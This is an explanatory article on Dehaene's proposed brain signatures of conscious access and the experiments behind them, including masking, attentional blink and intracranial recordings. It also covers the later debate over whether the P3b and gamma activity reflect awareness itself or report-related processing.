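# Dehaene's signatures of conscious access: the experiments, the book "Consciousness and the Brain", and the dispute over what they mark

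## 1998 to 2007: masking and the attentional blink point to ignition and the P3b

Conscious access occurs when a piece of information becomes available for a person to report, hold in mind and reason with. Much of what reaches the eyes and ears never becomes available in this way, though the brain may still process it in some depth. From the late 1990s, the French cognitive neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues at the Cognitive Neuroimaging Unit near Paris (Unicog) tried to find out what happens in the brain when a person becomes conscious of a stimulus. They eventually proposed four measurable "signatures" of conscious access: a sudden late surge of activity called ignition, a slow electrical wave on the scalp called the P3b, a late burst of fast electrical fluctuations (gamma activity), and synchrony between distant brain areas. Dehaene's 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain*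 combined the four into one account. Other researchers doubt this account because some of the signatures may mark what a person does after seeing something, such as preparing to report it.

Dehaene and Changeux (2011), in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, distinguish two senses of the word "conscious". A patient can be conscious, meaning awake, and a driver can be conscious of a red light. The signatures concern the second sense. Participants in these experiments are awake throughout, but they may or may not become aware of a brief stimulus.

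The basic method is to compare trials on which people see a stimulus with trials on which they miss it, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Ideally the display is identical on both, so that any difference in brain activity cannot come from what is on the screen. Unicog mostly used two ways of making people miss a stimulus. Backward masking hides a briefly flashed target image by showing another image, the mask, just after it. The time from the start of the target to the start of the mask is the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), and lengthening it by a few hundredths of a second can make an invisible target visible. In the attentional blink, people fail to see a second target that comes a few hundred milliseconds after a first one that demands attention, although they would easily see it if they were free to attend to it.

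Whether a trial counts as "seen" depends mainly on what the participant says. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) defended this choice in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*. They argued that subjective reports are what a science of consciousness has to explain, so experimenters should record them as data, without assuming that people describe the workings of their own minds correctly. The stricter alternative is to call a stimulus unconscious only if people cannot beat chance when forced to guess about it. Dehaene and Changeux noted that this rule tends to overestimate conscious perception, because people often guess better than chance while denying that they saw anything.

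Most of the evidence from this period comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage on the scalp millisecond by millisecond. Ongoing brain activity hides the response to any single flash, so researchers repeat the stimulus many times, align the recordings to its onset, and average them. Activity without fixed timing relative to the stimulus cancels out, leaving the event-related potential, a series of positive and negative waves of a few microvolts at most. P1 and N1 are the first large positive and negative waves, and both arise mostly from visual areas. The P3b, which several of the papers simply call P3, is a broad positive wave that starts roughly 300 ms after the stimulus. Dehaene and Changeux judged it the most consistent correlate of visibility in such recordings. However, a half-sized wave in the average could come from a half-sized response on every trial or a full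 response on half of them.

### What the global neuronal workspace predicts

Dehaene's group already had a theory when it approached these recordings. In 1989 the psychologist Bernard Baars had proposed that the mind consists of many specialised processors working in parallel, and that one coalition of them at a time gains access to a shared "workspace" that broadcasts its output to all the others. In 1998 Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux simulated a version of this idea with model neurons, and in 2001 Dehaene and Naccache set out the general framework, which they called the global neuronal workspace.

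On this theory, circuits that recognise faces, read words or prepare movements can all run unconsciously. Workspace neurons, which have long-range connections and are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, link these circuits. A piece of information becomes conscious when enough workspace neurons take it up and make it available to memory, evaluation, attention and action, including speech. Dehaene and Naccache postulated that this availability is what we experience as a conscious state, rather than the cause of a separate experience. In their account, different circuits join and leave the workspace from moment to moment, so it is not a fixed set of areas.

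The most important part of the theory for the experiments is a feedback loop. Workspace neurons send signals back to the circuit that holds the information, which boosts its activity, and the circuit then drives the workspace harder. If the initial input is strong enough and lasts long enough, the loop sustains itself and activity jumps to a high level across many areas, a jump called ignition. Otherwise, activity fades before the loop closes.

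Dehaene and Naccache illustrated it with a very small network. A chain of processors passed activity forward, and one of them also had two-way connections with a workspace unit. Each unit's activity was an S-shaped function of its summed input, with some noise added. A short input burst travelled down the whole chain but activated the workspace only briefly. A slightly longer burst produced lasting activity in the workspace and the processors. They offered the network only as an aid to intuition, but it shows why the theory expects two thresholds. A stimulus must pass a low threshold to have any effect on the brain and a higher one for the person to become conscious of it. A stimulus between the two can influence later stages of processing, even those that prepare a movement, without the person knowing.

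The same loop may explain the attentional blink, because a second target cannot ignite the workspace while the first occupies it. In *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, a February 2026 lecture, Dehaene says a more detailed simulation from 2003 implied that the blink should be all-or-none and should last longer when the first target takes longer to process.

For the EEG, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, drew four predictions about what should happen as a masked stimulus becomes easier to see:

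- The first activity in visual cortex should be nearly the same whether or not the person sees the stimulus.
- Activity should travel further into the higher visual and parietal areas as the mask weakens.
- In the highest areas, above all the prefrontal cortex, activity should then either build up quickly or die away, with little in between.
- The late surge should appear in frontal, parietal and visual areas at the same time, which gives the visual areas a second peak.

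In the main rival theory, the decisive event happens earlier and further back in the brain. Victor Lamme and colleagues had proposed that short-range loops among visual areas are enough for perception, without the frontal lobes. Others placed the event earlier still, at about 100 ms, in the first sweep of activity through the visual system. Researchers could therefore, in principle, distinguish these theories by finding when and where brain activity first differs between seen and unseen trials.

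### Masked words and the attentional blink

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001) made an early brain-wide comparison of visible and masked words in *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*. They flashed four-letter French words for 29 ms in a stream of random shapes. Participants detected 90% of the words when blank screens came directly before and after each word, but only 0.7% when shapes replaced the blanks. With the shapes in place, people asked to pick the hidden word out of two did no better than guessing.

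Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, still showed a response to masked words in the left-hemisphere regions that handle written words. As a share of the response to visible words, it fell from 19% in early visual cortex to 8.6% in the fusiform region that recognises letter strings and 5.2% in the precentral cortex further forward. The team detected no response to masked words in prefrontal or parietal areas. A masked word also sped up a decision about the same word shown visibly just afterwards, even when the case changed from "radio" to "RADIO", so the brain had identified the letters, not just registered their shapes. In the EEG, visible words evoked a large P3 that peaked at 476 ms, while masked words evoked only a localised positive wave about a sixth of the size.

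One weakness of the comparison was that participants silently named the words, which they could do only with words they saw. Dehaene and colleagues conceded that part of the frontal activity probably came from the naming. They wrote that further research was needed to determine which of the differences help to cause perception and which only follow from it. The two displays also differed physically, since the masks and blanks came in a different order.

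In 2005 Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene used the attentional blink to remove the difference in the display between seen and unseen trials. Participants watched a rapid series of letter strings containing two targets. The first was a string such as OXXO, and the second was a number word such as CINQ (French for "five"). The second target came three or eight screens after the first, at a lag of 258 or 688 ms. The short lag falls inside the blink, when people see the same word on some trials and miss it on others. The long lag falls outside it. After each series participants rated how well they had seen the number word.

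Words missed during the blink evoked the P1 and N1 waves just as seen words did, so these two waves are not sufficient for seeing a word. The responses diverged rapidly at about 270 ms, after which several waves appeared only for seen words, and activity spread to a network of frontal, parietal and temporal areas. In summarising the experiment two years later, however, Del Cul and colleagues also described an intermediate period, from 170 to 300 ms, in which the responses to seen and missed words had already begun to differ.

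Sergent and Dehaene had published a separate finding from the visibility ratings in 2004. Participants could place a cursor anywhere along a scale to rate how well they had seen a word, but their ratings fell into two clusters, one near "not seen" and one near full visibility, with few in between. Dehaene (2026) still presents the blink results under the heading of all-or-nothing perception. A self-amplifying loop would produce these two clusters, but rating is itself a decision, and people might sort graded impressions into two categories when asked to judge them. Brain recordings across the whole range from invisible to visible would be a better test, but the blink experiment used only two lags and could not provide them.

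### Six delays and one wave

Del Cul and colleagues ran that test with masking. Twelve people saw a digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) for 16 ms at one of four places near the centre of the screen. Four letters, two Ms and two Es, then appeared around the digit's location and stayed for 250 ms. The SOA was 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 ms. On other trials the mask appeared alone. Participants waited 800 ms, so that their answers would not disturb the recording, then said whether the digit was larger or smaller than five and rated its visibility on a scale with 21 positions. Each person did 592 trials, with extra ones at 50 and 66 ms, where the team expected a mixture of seen and unseen digits.

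Ratings again split into two groups, with a trough about a quarter of the way along the scale, which the team took as the border between "not seen" and "seen". Ratings passed this border on 0.3% of trials with no digit and 97.4% of trials at the longest SOA. As the SOA increased, the share of digits seen followed an S-shaped curve that was steep from 33 to 66 ms, with an average midpoint across participants of 43.9 ms. Accuracy in comparing the digit with five followed a similar curve, with a midpoint of 40.8 ms. But at SOAs of 50 and 66 ms, people made this comparison at better than chance even on trials where they said they had seen nothing.

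In EEG recordings, the mask evokes waves that overlap with the digit's waves by a different amount at each SOA. To separate them, the team lined up all recordings on the start of the mask, subtracted the average response to the mask alone, and lined up the remainder on the start of the digit. This revealed five waves that belonged to the digit: P1a, P1b, N1, N2 and P3. The subtraction was imperfect because the brain's response to the mask weakens as the SOA lengthens. Subtracting a fixed mask response therefore removed too much at long SOAs and left two artificial bumps, which the team recognised because their timing followed the mask and not the digit.

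To count as a correlate of conscious access, a wave had to pass two tests. One concerned the shape of its growth. Almost any wave that masking affects will get larger as the SOA gets longer, and will therefore correlate with visibility to some degree. The more telling property is whether the wave shares the sudden rise in the reports. Writing $A(s)$ for the size of a wave at an SOA of $s$ milliseconds, the team required that

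$$A(66)-A(33) \;>\; [A(33)-A(16)] + [A(83)-A(66)].$$

The interval on the left is 33 ms wide, and the two on the right add up to 34 ms. A wave that grew linearly would give nearly equal amounts on both sides and fail, as would one that grew quickly at the shortest SOAs and then levelled off. A wave passes only if most of its growth occurs around the visibility threshold.

The other test was whether a wave differed between digits that participants reported seeing and digits they reported missing when the SOA was held at 50 ms, close to threshold. The display was the same on both kinds of trial. This comparison included nine participants, because three others had too few trials of one kind.

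| Wave evoked by the digit | Grew with longer SOA | Steepest rise at the visibility threshold | Differed between seen and unseen digits at 50 ms | Present for unseen digits at 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1a | No | No | No | Yes |
| P1b | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| N1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| N2 | Yes | No | No | Not reliably |
| P3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but smaller |

Only the P3 passed both tests. On electrodes over the middle of the head, the waveforms for seen and unseen trials overlapped until about 270 ms, after which the positive wave was larger on seen trials. The S-shaped dependence on SOA appeared at about the same time, between 270 and 300 ms. A direct comparison confirmed that this dependence was more S-shaped for the P3 than for the N2 just before it (p = 0.021, or 0.039 after correcting for the P3's slightly greater size).

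The N2 began at a fixed time after the digit and stopped at a fixed time after the mask, as if the mask cut short a build-up of evidence in the visual areas. It also grew with the SOA. If the team had compared only a heavily masked digit with a lightly masked one, as many earlier studies did, they would have found a larger N2 for the visible digit and could easily have called it a correlate of consciousness. Activity in the back of the brain built up as masking weakened, much as Lamme's account would have it, but it did not separate seen from unseen digits when the SOA stayed the same. The team's argument against the early-vision theories rests largely on this result.

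To find where the late activity came from, the team fitted the scalp voltages with a model of 10,000 small current sources spread over the cortex. Before about 300 ms, modelled activity moved from the back of the head into parietal and temporal areas and grew roughly in proportion to the SOA. After that, it rose abruptly in the lower frontal cortex, but only at SOAs that allowed people to see the digit, and the visual areas became active again at the same time. This pattern agrees with all four predictions. It is weaker evidence than the timing because many different arrangements of sources can produce the same scalp voltages, as Del Cul and colleagues acknowledged. They still considered the frontal and parietal contribution the clearest evidence for the workspace over local loops in the visual system.

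An S-shaped curve of average P3 size fits a sudden jump on each trial, as ignition predicts, but it also fits a response that grows steeply yet continuously. For this reason, Dehaene accepts in *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, another lecture of February 2026, that mean activity is a poor signature of an abrupt split. The match with the reports also leaves the source of the wave uncertain. A wave that came from deciding "I saw it", or from storing the digit for the questions 800 ms later, would follow the same S-shaped curve and differ in the same way between seen and unseen trials at 50 ms, so neither test can separate it from a wave that is part of seeing the digit.

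Del Cul and colleagues acknowledged several other weaknesses. Unseen digits at an SOA of 50 ms still evoked a small P3 when compared with the mask alone, so the presence of the wave does not by itself show that someone saw the digit. Seeing the digit went with a sudden enlargement of the wave's later part. On the workspace theory, the small P3 is a failed ignition, brief activity in the same areas that never becomes self-sustaining. That interpretation is consistent with the simulations, but it makes the signature a matter of size and duration, and a single recording does not show where the threshold for ignition lies.

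The statistics were also weak, and the team had checked many waves, so they could not fully exclude that the P3 result was a false positive. They thought it unlikely because two analyses agreed and earlier work had predicted the outcome. The agreement provides some support because the analyses used different digit trials, though from the same participants. The test of shape used the trials at 16, 33, 66 and 83 ms, and the other test used only those at 50 ms. The negative result is weaker. Finding no early difference in averaged scalp voltages from nine people does not show that there was none, and Del Cul and colleagues noted that single-cell recordings or measures of synchrony might reveal one before 270 ms. The unit next recorded from electrodes inside patients' brains. Del Cul and colleagues added that they had found only a correlation, and that someone would have to interfere with the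 late activity to learn whether perception depends on it.

Del Cul and colleagues' most lasting reservation concerned the task, which required every participant to compare and rate the digit on every trial. They acknowledged that an experiment without overt report might show conscious perception with no such global activity, or with activity in only some of these areas. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022) later classed the late P3 among the signals that depend on report.

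## 2009 to 2014: recordings inside the brain and the four signatures of Dehaene's book

Scalp electrodes blur signals from wide stretches of cortex and capture the fastest fluctuations poorly. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and these electrodes pick up activity from a few millimetres of tissue. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) used such recordings from ten patients to compare brain responses to masked and visible words.

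Each word appeared for 29 ms after a row of hash signs. A row of ampersands followed it on masked trials, and nothing followed it on visible trials. The patients had to judge whether each word was threatening (such as "danger") or neutral (such as "cousin"), even if they saw no word. On about a third of the trials, a blank replaced the word. The team subtracted the response to these blanks to isolate the response to the word from the response to the masks.

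The index d′ in the table measures how well the patients told threatening words from neutral ones. Zero means that they were guessing.

| Measure | Masked words | Visible words |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminability (d′) | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| Sites that responded | 43 of 176 (24%) | 121 of 176 (69%) |
| Occipital sites that responded | 22 of 55 | 42 of 55 |
| Frontal sites that responded | 6 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
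| Mean duration of a response | 60 ms | 378 ms |

For roughly the first 200 ms, masked and visible words evoked similar activity in the back of the brain. The responses then separated, at 215 ms in the occipital lobe, 275 ms in the temporal lobe and 347 ms in the frontal lobe. The workspace theory predicts this order.

Other results fit the theory less well. A quarter of the responses to masked words were still present 600 to 700 ms after the word, although under the theory, unconscious activity should have faded by then. Gaillard and colleagues suggested that local loops or the patients' efforts to see the word had prolonged this activity. The frontal evidence is also limited, because all 19 frontal sites came from only two patients and none lay in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a central part of the proposed workspace.

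### Gamma power and beta synchrony

Gaillard and colleagues measured gamma activity as power, the strength of the fluctuations at a single site. Between 100 and 200 ms, power in the high-gamma band (50 to 100 cycles per second, or Hz) rose for both masked and visible words, with no reliable difference between them. From 200 to 300 ms the rise was small for masked words and large for visible words, and from 300 to 500 ms it continued only for visible words. A burst of gamma activity therefore does not by itself show that someone saw the word, because only the late, sustained part separated the two conditions. The timing is approximate because the team calculated power over 320 ms windows, so a window centred on 150 ms includes activity from as late as 310 ms.

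Synchrony, by contrast, concerns the relation between two sites. They are in phase synchrony at a given frequency if one leads the other by the same fraction of a cycle on trial after trial, however strong or weak the two signals are. A standard measure is the phase-locking value. If the two sites have phases $\phi_{1,k}$ and $\phi_{2,k}$ on trial $k$, then over $N$ trials

$$\mathrm{PLV}=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\,i(\phi_{1,k}-\phi_{2,k})}\right|.$$

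Each trial contributes an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of the phase difference. If the difference is the same every time, the arrows line up and their average has length 1. If it varies at random, the arrows cancel out and their average has a length close to 0. Gaillard and colleagues' coherence measure used the same scale. *Long-range phase synchronization of high-frequency oscillations in human cortex* (Arnulfo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the spread of signals through the head inflates such values on the scalp, since one source can reach two electrodes at once. Electrodes inside the brain are less prone to this, especially if researchers subtract the signals of neighbouring contacts, as Gaillard's team did.

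Across 1,283 pairs of sites, visible words increased synchrony in the beta band (13 to 30 Hz) between 300 and 500 ms, but masked words did not. In the 72 pairs that spanned the two hemispheres, beta synchrony rose for visible words and fell for masked ones. The team found no increase in high-gamma synchrony, and beta power fell while beta synchrony rose. Gamma activity became stronger at individual sites, while the timing between distant sites became more regular in the slower beta band, so "gamma synchrony" would be the wrong name for these results.

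The team's earlier simulations had linked conscious access to gamma oscillations, though the exact frequency depended on the signal delays the modellers chose. Gaillard and colleagues explained the beta result by noting that signals take 5 to 15 ms to cross large distances in the cortex. That is a large part of a gamma cycle but a small part of a beta cycle, so distant areas should synchronise more easily at the slower beta rhythm. This explanation is plausible, but the delays do not strictly rule out faster synchrony. Arnulfo and colleagues found that even oscillations of 100 to 400 Hz can synchronise between distant regions of the human cortex. In 2007 Lucia Melloni and colleagues had also reported long-distance gamma synchrony for consciously perceived words, using scalp recordings.

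The remaining measure, Granger causality, tests whether one site's past helps to predict another site's present. The team first predicted the signal at each site from its own previous 20 ms, then added the previous 20 ms from a second site and checked how much the prediction improved. Between 300 and 500 ms, visible words increased this improvement across many distant pairs of sites, but masked words did not. The improvement appeared in both directions, with a slight excess from back to front that would not be significant after correction for the number of time windows tested. The clearest excess from front to back came between 200 and 300 ms for *masked* words. The team had not predicted this and tentatively attributed it to the effort of trying to see the words. Despite its name, the method cannot establish causation, because a third area that drives both sites with different delays would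 produce the same pattern.

The very small p-values for synchrony and Granger causality make these results look more certain than they are. The tests treated every pair of sites as a separate observation, but the pairs came from only ten people, and many pairs shared a site. Doctors placed the electrodes according to each patient's medical needs, so the team rarely recorded frontal and posterior sites in the same patient. It therefore could not test whether the two regions synchronise during conscious perception, which is the most important question for the theory.

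The comparison also had two weaknesses of the 2001 experiment on masked words, which Gaillard and colleagues acknowledged. The displays differed physically, and patients could do the task only with the words they saw. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of human intracranial studies, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) note that the field has since moved towards faint stimuli that people sometimes see and sometimes miss under identical conditions. They also point out that all the studies of long-distance connectivity they discuss required reports, so the synchrony may come from processing that follows perception.

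Gaillard and colleagues concluded that no single measure uniquely marked conscious experience. Masked words also evoked frontal responses, gamma activity and a brief rise in beta synchrony within the visual cortex. Visible words differed in that several measures changed together after about 300 ms and stayed changed. The measures are not fully independent, however, since periods with larger voltage changes also tended to have more gamma power.

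### Later evidence on gamma and the thalamus

In 1990, long before these recordings, Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed that neurons firing together at around 40 Hz, in the gamma range, might underlie consciousness. By 2016 Koch had abandoned gamma as a marker. Many early experiments had not separated seeing a stimulus from paying attention to it. When researchers separated the two, high-frequency gamma synchrony accompanied attention whether or not people saw the stimulus. Gamma synchrony can also persist or even increase in early sleep, under anaesthesia and during seizures. In the visual cortex, some patterns, such as gratings, reliably evoke narrow-band gamma oscillations, but natural images that people see clearly may not evoke them.

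Most of this evidence counts against gamma synchrony or narrow-band oscillations, and only indirectly against a late rise in power across a broad band. Stockart and colleagues describe an experiment that provides more direct evidence about power. Nine patients watched a ring change in contrast. At one point its contrast was always the same, but they could see it only if the preceding ring had been fainter. High-gamma power in frontal, temporal and occipital areas rose when the ring was invisible and fell when it was visible. The patients had to report the ring's disappearance later in the trial, so its apparent disappearance may have mattered more to them. If so, high-gamma power followed what was important for the task. That would be unsurprising, since researchers usually take high-gamma power as a sign of how strongly nearby neurons are firing, and neurons fire for many reasons.

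The evidence for long-distance synchrony has become stronger. Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified* reported that in 2025 Zepeng Fang and colleagues recorded at the same time from the prefrontal cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain connected to most of the cortex. Their five patients had electrodes implanted because of chronic headaches. The patients looked at gratings near the threshold of visibility and responded with matched eye movements whether or not they had seen one, so the movements could not easily explain differences in brain activity between seen and unseen gratings. Activity in the intralaminar and medial parts of the thalamus distinguished seen from unseen gratings earlier and more strongly than activity in the prefrontal cortex did.

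According to Dehaene, synchrony appeared at around 200 ms, first within the thalamus and then between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex. It followed a slow theta rhythm of 2 to 8 Hz, whose phase predicted the strength of high-gamma activity. Dehaene suggests that the theta rhythm opens a brief window in which the cortex can ignite. Liad Mudrik, a co-author of Stockart's review, told Scientific American (2025) that the task may have tracked attention to a grating rather than conscious experience of it. Studies have also linked awareness to long-distance synchrony in the theta, beta and gamma bands, which supports the general claim that distant areas coordinate but leaves the signature without one particular measurement for researchers to look for.

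### The four signatures in *Consciousness and the Brain*

Dehaene (2009) had already presented these findings together in *Signatures of Consciousness*, a talk in Paris. He described the P3 wave, high-gamma activity, "massive synchrony across distant regions", and amplified activity that spreads to frontal and parietal areas. His 2014 book turned these into a list of four signatures.

In chapter 4, Dehaene reserves the word "signature" for brain activity that belongs to conscious processing itself. He argues that a correlation with seeing is not enough. The state of the brain before a stimulus appears, for example, can predict whether a person will see it but is not part of seeing it. This standard is demanding because it should also exclude whatever follows from seeing, such as judging a word or preparing an answer, which the 2009 experiment could not exclude.

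| Signature in the book | How Dehaene describes it | What the 2009 recordings found |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition | Activity grows like an avalanche and reaches parietal and prefrontal areas | Visible words evoked longer and more widespread responses, but few sites were frontal |
| P3 wave | A late wave appears when a person sees a word | Late, sustained voltage changes inside the brain; the team did not record the scalp wave |
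| Gamma activity | Power rises markedly from about 300 ms, and much less without awareness | Power rose from 100 ms for all words, but after 300 ms only for visible ones |
| Long-distance synchrony | Distant regions form a "brain web" and exchange signals in both directions | Synchrony rose in the beta band, and Granger causality rose in both directions |

The book's account of gamma is close to the data. Dehaene rejects the idea that gamma waves occur only with consciousness, and treats the late increase in gamma as the signature. The book also lists gamma and synchrony separately, which avoids a confusion the talk could cause, where Dehaene said that synchrony begins "as the brain begins to oscillate at these high frequencies". Between the talk and the book, a review by Dehaene and Changeux (2011) described long-distance synchronisation "at beta and gamma frequencies", which is broader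 than what Gaillard and colleagues had found. The image of a brain-wide web also goes beyond what the 2009 recordings showed, because they rarely covered the front and back of the same brain.

Dehaene uses the workspace theory to explain why the four signatures should occur together. The feedback that ignites the workspace also suppresses competing signals and appears on the scalp as the late P3. Neurons in the ignited network fire intensely, which raises gamma power. Synchrony arises because areas that encode different features, such as a word's spelling, sound and pronunciation, settle on the same object.

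Dehaene supports this account with computer simulations of spiking neurons in the cortex and thalamus, which he says reproduce all four signatures. The simulations show that one mechanism could generate the signatures, but they are weaker as a test of the theory, because the modellers already knew several of the experimental results and could choose the delays. Gaillard and colleagues described their study of oscillations as exploring a broad proposal, since the first versions of the theory had not specified a frequency. They added that future simulations would have to explain why synchrony appeared in the beta band and why beta power fell.

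The book also describes experiments in which magnetic pulses or implanted electrodes make people see flashes of light that are not there. These experiments show that brain activity can cause an experience, but not that any of the four signatures is the cause.

### Infants and unresponsive patients

If the signatures are valid, they could reveal consciousness in people who cannot report it. In 2013 Sid Kouider, Dehaene and colleagues showed infants masked faces for between 17 and 250 ms. Other evidence indicated that infants turn towards such a face only if it lasts at least 100 ms. The infants' brain responses had two stages, as in adults. The early stage grew steadily with the face's duration, while a very late stage jumped at a threshold. Five-month-olds already showed this pattern, though about three times more slowly than adults. In the book, Dehaene concludes that young infants are conscious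 and suggests that their nerve fibres are slow because they still lack much of their insulating myelin. The experiment shows that infants have a late threshold response, but this is evidence of consciousness only if one accepts that the same response marks consciousness in adults.

Dehaene's colleagues devised a test for unresponsive patients that uses sequences of five tones. If the fifth tone differs from the other four, the brain produces an early response to the change, even in coma. After many such sequences, listeners come to expect the odd tone, and five identical tones surprise them. To notice this, a person must keep track of the pattern across sequences, and Dehaene argues that only a conscious person can do this. In the 2009 talk he reported that the late P3-like response to the unexpected identical tones was absent in coma and in most vegetative patients, who have periods of wakefulness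 but show no sign of awareness. It was present in most minimally conscious patients, who respond occasionally.

A positive result is more informative than a negative one, because a conscious patient who cannot concentrate could fail the test. Dehaene reported that even healthy, conscious people lose the late response when they are distracted. In the book he recommends using several different tests, including brain scans in which patients answer questions by imagining playing tennis or thinking about their apartment. Later studies of patients cast more doubt on the P3b as a marker of consciousness.

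### Access and felt experience

All these experiments study conscious access. Many philosophers distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, such as the sharpness of a toothache. In *From Consciousness and the Brain*, an excerpt from the book's introduction, Dehaene calls the distinction "highly misleading" and says that it "leads down a slippery slope to dualism", the view that the mind is something separate from matter. He advises explaining access first, and expects the apparently insoluble problem of private experience to disappear once scientists understand how information becomes reportable.

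The philosopher Ned Block, who made the distinction prominent, thinks that experience can occur without access. In a well-known example, George Sperling's experiments of 1960, people who briefly saw twelve letters could name only about four. But when a tone played just after the letters vanished indicated which row to read out, they could name most of that row, whichever it was. Block infers that they experienced more letters than they could access. Dehaene holds that the other letters were available for access but not yet conscious, and that people feel they saw everything because they could have accessed any of it. Both sides accept the reports, so the results alone do not settle the question.

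Block also denies that experience without access would have to be useless. In his reply to Dehaene, he suggested that phenomenal consciousness normally "greases the wheels of cognitive access". His distinction doesn't require dualism either. Lamme's local loops in the visual cortex, for example, would be a purely physical basis for experience without access. The more serious problem for Dehaene is that his experiments rely on reports, so they could not detect an experience that a person is unable to report. If Block is right, all four signatures could reliably mark access and still occur too late to mark the beginning of experience.

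Dehaene raises a version of this worry himself. He asks in the book why late firing, ignition and synchrony should "ever create a subjective state of mind" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Stanislas Dehaene*). This is close to what philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness. He answers that the problem "just seems hard because it engages ill-defined intuitions" and will go away as neuroscience and computer simulation advance.

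Several reviewers praised the book's science but not this answer. The psychologist James Kalat called it "beautifully written, erudite, thoughtful" but objected that it dismissed the hard problem in little more than a page. He also asked why humans should be conscious when they perform certain functions if computers can perform virtually the same ones without consciousness. In *New Scientist*, Alun Anderson recommended the book for its experiments but agreed with critics that brain-wide information sharing does not solve the hard problem. Matthew Hutson, in *The Washington Post*, found it "smart, thorough and lucid" and admired the work on neural correlates. But he thought consciousness differs from other things science has explained because it is private and subjective, so past successes do not show that the hard problem will disappear too.

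## 2011 to 2026: the P3b when nobody has to report

Two years before Dehaene's book, *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* (Aru, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012) raised a more practical objection to the search for signatures. The difference in brain activity between seen and unseen trials includes what leads up to an experience and what follows from it, as well as the experience itself, even when the display is identical.

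One of their examples shows that a close correlation can mislead. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, fire when a patient recognises a picture and stay silent when the patient does not, matching the patient's reports almost perfectly. But losing this region impairs only the ability to form lasting memories. People without it still see normally from moment to moment, so the firing is a consequence of seeing.

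Under the workspace theory, such consequences are hard to avoid, because people remember, judge and report what they have access to. All this activity shows up when seen trials are compared with unseen ones. Asking for an answer on every trial does not solve the problem, because on an unseen trial the person has no stimulus to hold in mind. Timing does not solve it either, because the medial temporal neurons respond at about 300 ms, just when the P3b starts. Aru and colleagues recommended varying the causes and consequences of perception separately, then looking for activity that accompanies perception every time.

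One of them, Lucia Melloni, had already led an experiment of this kind, reported in *Expectations Change the Signatures and Timing of Electrophysiological Correlates of Perceptual Awareness* (2011). People rated how well they could see a letter in visual noise. In one condition they did not know what to expect, while in the other they already had the letter in mind because they had just seen clearer versions of it. They saw the letter about equally often in both. Without expectations, seen and unseen trials differed at about 100 ms and again at the P3. With expectations, both differences disappeared, and a wave at about 200 ms tracked perception most consistently. Aru and colleagues inferred that the P3 may reflect storing a new item in working memory, which is unnecessary if the item is already there.

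Another interpretation of the same result, given in the Max Planck Society's *Expectations speed up conscious perception*, is that people became conscious of the letter sooner when they could predict it, with the EEG pattern for conscious perception arriving 100 ms earlier. That would be easier for the workspace theory to accommodate, since ignition could start earlier. On both interpretations, however, people can consciously see something without a P3b.

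### Pitts's three phases

Pitts, Martínez and Hillyard (2012), in *Visual Processing of Contour Patterns under Conditions of Inattentional Blindness*, studied what happens to the P3b when people see something they have no use for. They relied on the fact that people absorbed in one task can miss an obvious but unexpected object. In the best-known demonstration, many viewers fail to notice a woman in a gorilla costume.

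Participants looked at a grid of 400 short white lines inside a ring of eight red discs. About once a second the lines turned to new positions for 300 ms. On 40% of trials some of them lined up to form a square, on 10% they formed a diamond, and on the rest they stayed random. The types of display were the same throughout the experiment, which had three phases:

1. People watched the ring and pressed a key whenever a disc dimmed. Over ten one-minute runs, the square appeared 240 times. The researchers then asked whether people had noticed any pattern and showed them six examples, four of which had never appeared. Of the 38 participants, 20 had missed the square.
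2. People went on watching for dim discs. The questions had alerted them to the patterns, and afterwards everyone reported having seen the square, although it still had nothing to do with their task.
3. People ignored the ring and looked for diamonds. They now had to tell each square from a diamond, but they did not press a key for squares.

The team discarded six noisy recordings, which left 16 people who had missed the square in the first phase and 16 who had noticed it. The phases always ran in the same order, so fatigue or familiarity could have changed the brain's responses over the session. The team therefore compared squares with random patterns within each phase. Pitts, Padwal and colleagues later measured the P3 in the same recordings, in *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness* (2014).

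| Response to squares minus response to random patterns | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness negativity, people who first missed the square | −0.03 µV | −0.43 µV | Present, and larger |
| Awareness negativity, people who noticed it at once | −0.69 µV | −0.33 µV (marginal) | Present, and larger |
| P3, people who first missed the square | 0.04 µV | 0.23 µV | 3.06 µV |
| P3, people who noticed it at once | −0.07 µV | 0.34 µV | 4.10 µV |

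The awareness negativity in the table is the visual awareness negativity, a negative wave over the back of the head that other researchers had already linked to seeing. Here it peaked at 300 to 340 ms in the first two phases and at 220 to 260 ms in the third. It appeared when people knew about the square, whether or not the square mattered to their task. An earlier negative wave appeared even in people who missed the square, so their brains had grouped the lines into a shape without their noticing. The P3 appeared reliably only in the third phase.

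Scalp gamma activity at 30 to 40 Hz followed the same pattern as the P3, which counts against a second of Dehaene's signatures, though less clearly. In a follow-up experiment, shapes that people saw but did not need still evoked slightly more gamma activity than random patterns did. Also, Gaillard and colleagues had measured a higher band, from electrodes inside the brain.

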